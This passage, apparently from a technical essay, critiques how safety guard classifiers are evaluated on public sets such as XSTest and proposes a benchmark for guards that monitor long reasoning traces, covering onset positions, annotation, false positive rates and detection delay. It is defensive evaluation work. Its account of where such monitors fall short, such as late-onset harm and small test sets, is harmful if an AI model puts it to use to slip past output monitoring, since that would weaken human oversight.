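Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by separately reporting the share of safe content allowed, which is one minus the false positive rate. But the public sets have too few safe responses to measure a low rate. XSTest has 368, and the false positive rates of 3.80% for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 4.62% for SentGuard correspond to 14 and 17 of them, a difference of three responses. Even a guard with no false alarms on XSTest could have an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.8%, by the usual 95% bound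 of 3/n for n responses. Anthropic set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of real conversations, and 368 responses are too few to show whether a guard meets that standard.

### A better test

A test for guards on long, reasoning-heavy output would need the following:

1. **Natural traces of 5,000 to 50,000 tokens.** They should come from several reasoning models with different amounts of safety training. Researchers should select long traces, not paste filler around short ones, and keep the boundary between trace and answer so that they can score each part.
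2. **Unsafe responses with onsets at varied positions.** A thousand would do, with 200 in each fifth of the response's length. Since most harm in existing sets starts early, the team would have to generate many more traces than it keeps.
3. **Onsets marked by people.** Three annotators would each mark the first unsafe sentence. Where they disagree, the test should record the range between the earliest and latest marks instead of discarding the trace.
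4. **Long harmless traces on sensitive subjects.** These should include medical, legal and security questions, fiction about violence, and traces in which the model discusses a danger at length before refusing. About 5,000 would allow a reasonable measurement at a false positive rate of 1%: the expected 50 false alarms would put the true rate between about 0.7% and 1.3%. Measuring 0.1% equally well would take about 50,000.
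5. **A written policy with three levels of severity.** Evaluators could then score strict and lenient guards against the labels that suit them, with each guard's mode fixed in advance.
6. **Recall at a fixed false positive rate per response.** A response would count as wrongly flagged if the guard flagged it at any point. Evaluators would set each guard's threshold on one half of the harmless traces and check the rate on the other half, then report recall separately for each range of lengths and onset positions.
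7. **Delay measured in tokens from the onset.** Flags that come before the onset should count separately, because they are forecasts, and a guard that guesses from the prompt would otherwise look fast.

Reading the traces would take the most time. A 20,000-token trace is about 15,000 words, or an hour of reading at 250 words a minute. Annotators can stop where the unsafe content begins, so three readings of each unsafe trace would take roughly 1,500 hours in total. Reading every harmless trace once would take another 5,000. It would be faster to have several language models mark suspicious sentences in the harmless traces, then have people check those sentences and read a random tenth of the traces in full. These models should not include any guard in the test or any model that labeled a guard's training data.
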